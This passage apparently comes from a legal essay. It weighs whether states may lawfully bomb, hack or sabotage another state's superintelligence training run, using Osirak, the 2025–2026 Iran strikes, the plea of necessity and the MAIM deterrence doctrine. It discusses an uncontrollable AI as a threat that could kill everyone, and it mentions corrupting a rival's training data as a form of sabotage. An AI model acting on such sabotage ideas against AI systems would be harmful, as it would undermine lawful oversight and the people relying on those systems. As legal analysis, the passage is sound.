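Some governments use a broader test. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by several factors, including how likely and how large the attack is, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it effectively. Britain endorsed these factors in 2017. Under this test, an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows when it will happen.

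The coalition's best argument is that the reasons for requiring imminence don't apply to a superintelligence that could hide, copy itself and kill everyone. States require an attack to be imminent because that shows force is needed. While an attack is remote, diplomacy may still prevent it, and the victim can usually wait and fight back later. With such a superintelligence, the last chance to stop it may come before anyone can prove it is dangerous, and nobody would be left to act in self-defence afterwards. If the law exists partly to let states survive, it seems perverse to make them wait until they no longer can.

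The argument is strong, but it relies on evidence that a chance to act may be lost rather than evidence of an attack. A last chance to prevent something justifies force only if that thing is likely to happen, and experts' estimates of that likelihood differ by several orders of magnitude. Bethlehem's factors were also meant for cases where an adversary is planning an attack. TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* acknowledges the case for a broader test but warns that, without strict standards of evidence, it could erase the difference between anticipating an attack and preventing a possible one.

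Other governments could use the broader test too. State H might decide that an American and Chinese monopoly on advanced chips threatened its existence, and bomb a chip factory before the monopoly became unbreakable. In 2004 a UN panel of former officials accepted force against imminent attacks but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council. The panel knew the Council might refuse to act, but still thought unilateral preventive war too dangerous because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

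### Osirak

Scher and colleagues offer several precedents for Protective Actions, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The United States and Britain relied on earlier Security Council resolutions to justify the 1998 bombing, so that case provides little evidence about self-defence. The list omits the precedent probably closest to a raid on State H.

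On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to strike before it started up because bombing a working reactor would spread radiation. This was a "last chance" argument like the coalition's. Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and accepted international inspections, said the reactor was for peaceful purposes.

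Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. State H could quote almost all of this, but AI has no inspection system comparable to the one Iraq had accepted.

The coalition could point out that the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, based her vote solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, which did not rule out a strike after diplomacy had failed. Many people also came to view the raid more favourably after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, although some historians think the raid drove Iraq to pursue a bomb in secret and with more determination. The resolution stands despite both arguments, and it is still the Council's clearest judgement on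 bombing a facility because of what it might later produce.

*Self-defence?* treats Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor at Al Kibar, in Syria, as another use of the same reasoning. Few governments protested, but Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. The lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that other governments accepted a legal claim.

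### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025. Its ambassador to the Security Council called the attack a "preventative strike", according to *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*. An essay in Just Security points out that, in a letter of 17 June, Israel cited an "existential and imminent threat" but did not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51.

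On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. It claimed collective self-defence of Israel in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, and said it aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It argued that diplomacy had failed and that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume Iran would never use a nuclear weapon. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), Iran replied that the US claim was "legally unfounded" and called the strikes aggression.

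Many lawyers agreed with Iran's legal position. Milanovic thought the Israeli operation almost certainly illegal. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues that Iran had no attack under way or about to begin, so neither Israel nor the United States could rely on Article 51. A group of international law scholars made the same case in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog. Governments were more divided. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to a Just Security essay that disputes Milanovic's analysis. But a government can affirm that right in general without agreeing that it covers an attack on a weapons programme.

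The United States and Israel began a much larger war on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were preparing for more talks. At that day's emergency Security Council meeting, Pakistan condemned the attack, China called its timing shocking, and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Britain said it had played no part. Several Gulf and European governments directed their criticism at Iran, which had fired back at American bases in neighbouring countries. L'Orient Today reports that France's ambassador asked all sides to respect international law.

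*The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that this time both attackers invoked Article 51 in writing. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, the US Mission to the United Nations described the war as the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way. It argued that any analysis of imminence must take account of Iran's conduct over decades, including attacks on American forces by groups Iran supports. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a critique in Just Security, was written by a lawyer who had once helped draft such letters and was unconvinced by this one.

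Both American letters would be hard to reuse against State H. The United States relied on Iran's hostility and a long list of past attacks, and did not argue that dangerous technology alone was enough to justify force. State H wants to sell chatbots and has not threatened or attacked anyone, so if the claim is doubtful against Iran, it is much weaker against State H.

A ceasefire in April ended the main campaign, but the United States has carried out limited strikes since September, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reports that it struck again on 7 November, while President Trump was claiming progress in talks. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile site after drones were launched at Bahrain, where American forces are based. An official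 called the strike self-defence against attacks on American personnel. That claim is closer to the wording of Article 51, although a state cannot claim self-defence against a lawful response to its own aggression.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that month that treating a potential future threat as grounds for force would let each state wage preventive war on its own judgement (The Tribune's *Araghchi asserts Iranian right to self-defense*). He has an interest in saying so, but most governments have taken the same view since Osirak. The recent strikes show that powerful states will sometimes attack a dangerous programme and escape condemnation by the Council, where the United States has a veto, but not that states generally accept a right to do so.

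### Would a strike be necessary and proportionate?

Even if the coalition could show that an attack was imminent, it would also have to prove that nothing short of force would work. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association (IBA) stresses in the IBA's *Airstrikes on Iran* that the burden of proof falls on the state that uses force. State H could ask whether the coalition had offered it monitored chips, proposed a temporary pause or given an embargo time to work. If State H had publicly refused such an offer, the refusal would be valuable evidence for the coalition.

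The strike must also be able to end the danger. After June 2025, the UN's nuclear inspectors could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Opinio Juris. Their director, Rafael Grossi, said in November 2026 that Iran had still given them no information about its declared material (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). Iran told them that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted. State H might similarly respond to a raid by replacing a cluster the coalition could watch with many small, hidden sites.

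Proportionality would be easier to satisfy. Lawyers generally compare the force used with what is needed to end the attack, so a night strike on an isolated data centre would be easier to justify than a long bombing campaign. If the danger of extinction were real and close, even considerable damage could be proportionate. Proving that danger would remain the coalition's main difficulty.

### Sabotage below the level of force

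Hacking might stop the training run without killing anyone, but it could still fall under the ban on force. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so one that physically destroyed State H's chips would probably count as force. Corn and Jensen note that many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has formally called it one.

They think corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force. It could still violate the customary rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen would judge coercion by the intended outcome. An operation may be coercive if the saboteur wants to dictate the other government's conduct or take away a protected choice. They accept that narrower operations that merely slow a rival down may not be coercive.

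The coalition would have trouble using that leeway, because its declared purpose is to overrule State H's decision to build. It could reply that no state is free to endanger everyone else, so the cluster is not purely State H's affair. But it would then have to show that the no-harm rule covers AI.

Governments also disagree about whether hacking can violate sovereignty without coercing anyone. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyberspace. France takes the opposite view, and the African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. On the French or African Union view, the coalition would break the law by entering State H's network, even if it altered nothing.

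If State H had already breached a duty, for example by refusing to assess the risk to its neighbours, the coalition might justify a non-forcible operation as a countermeasure. Temporarily interrupting the training would be easier to justify than erasing the model, because State H could later resume it.

### The plea of necessity

A state that has broken an obligation can sometimes plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the act must have been the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation or of the international community. To plead necessity, the coalition would not need to show that State H had broken any rule.

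The plea's standard of imminence is also helpful. In the Danube dam case of 1997, the ICJ accepted that a peril could be imminent even if it was far off, provided it was certain and inevitable. That would suit someone who was sure superintelligence would cause extinction, but a ten per cent risk, however serious, is not certain or inevitable.

But necessity cannot excuse aggression. Article 26 of the Commission's articles rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggression is such a norm. The General Assembly's definition of aggression includes bombarding another state's territory. Without this limit, a government that failed to prove self-defence could describe the same attack as necessary, and the conditions in Article 51 of the UN Charter would mean little.

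The Commission's commentary on necessity does include an example of bombing. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain eventually bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and nobody protested. But the owner had already abandoned the ship, and it was not on another state's territory, so the case does not support bombing a target inside State H. Some lawyers have suggested that necessity might excuse a minor use of force that falls short of aggression, but destroying a $300 million data centre would be hard to describe as minor.

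The plea of necessity might be more useful for limited cyber sabotage. If the coalition had strong evidence that a training run was about to produce an AI system no one could control, it could argue that it had to violate State H's sovereignty to interrupt the run. It might still owe compensation for the damage.

A state might also admit that its strike was unlawful and ask others to take the circumstances into account. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that the June 2025 strikes were not lawful self-defence, and considers other possible justifications or grounds for mitigating responsibility. Governments could respond leniently to a raid that killed nobody and stopped a real danger. Leniency would reduce the consequences of breaking the law, but would not make it lawful for another state to do the same.

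### Mutual sabotage

Some strategists expect states to sabotage dangerous AI projects whatever the law allows. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will wait while a rival builds superintelligence, because the result could destroy it whether or not the rival kept control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races ahead must expect covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and perhaps missile strikes on its data centres. They believe this standoff is already the default, and they want to keep it stable by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals inspect projects.

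In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that sabotage will restrain states from the recommendation that they should rely on it. He tests the prediction on a case in which the United States leads in AI development and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. The risk of war might deter China, or China might never see a clear point at which to act. He also observes that states are used to cyberattacks, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

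Neither the prediction nor the recommendation settles whether sabotage is lawful. States spy on and sabotage one another without claiming a legal right to, and they usually deny it when caught. Secret operations contribute little to customary law, because other governments cannot accept a practice as law if they do not know about it.

Deterrence also requires states to make their threats known, and Article 2(4) bans threatening force as well as using it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out in the stated circumstances would be. So if the coalition could not lawfully bomb State H's cluster, it could not lawfully threaten to bomb it either. Article 2(4) would not prevent the coalition from warning of sanctions or lawful countermeasures. State H probably could do little to sabotage American or Chinese data centres in return,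 so the deterrence would not be mutual, and State H would have more reason to seek the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.
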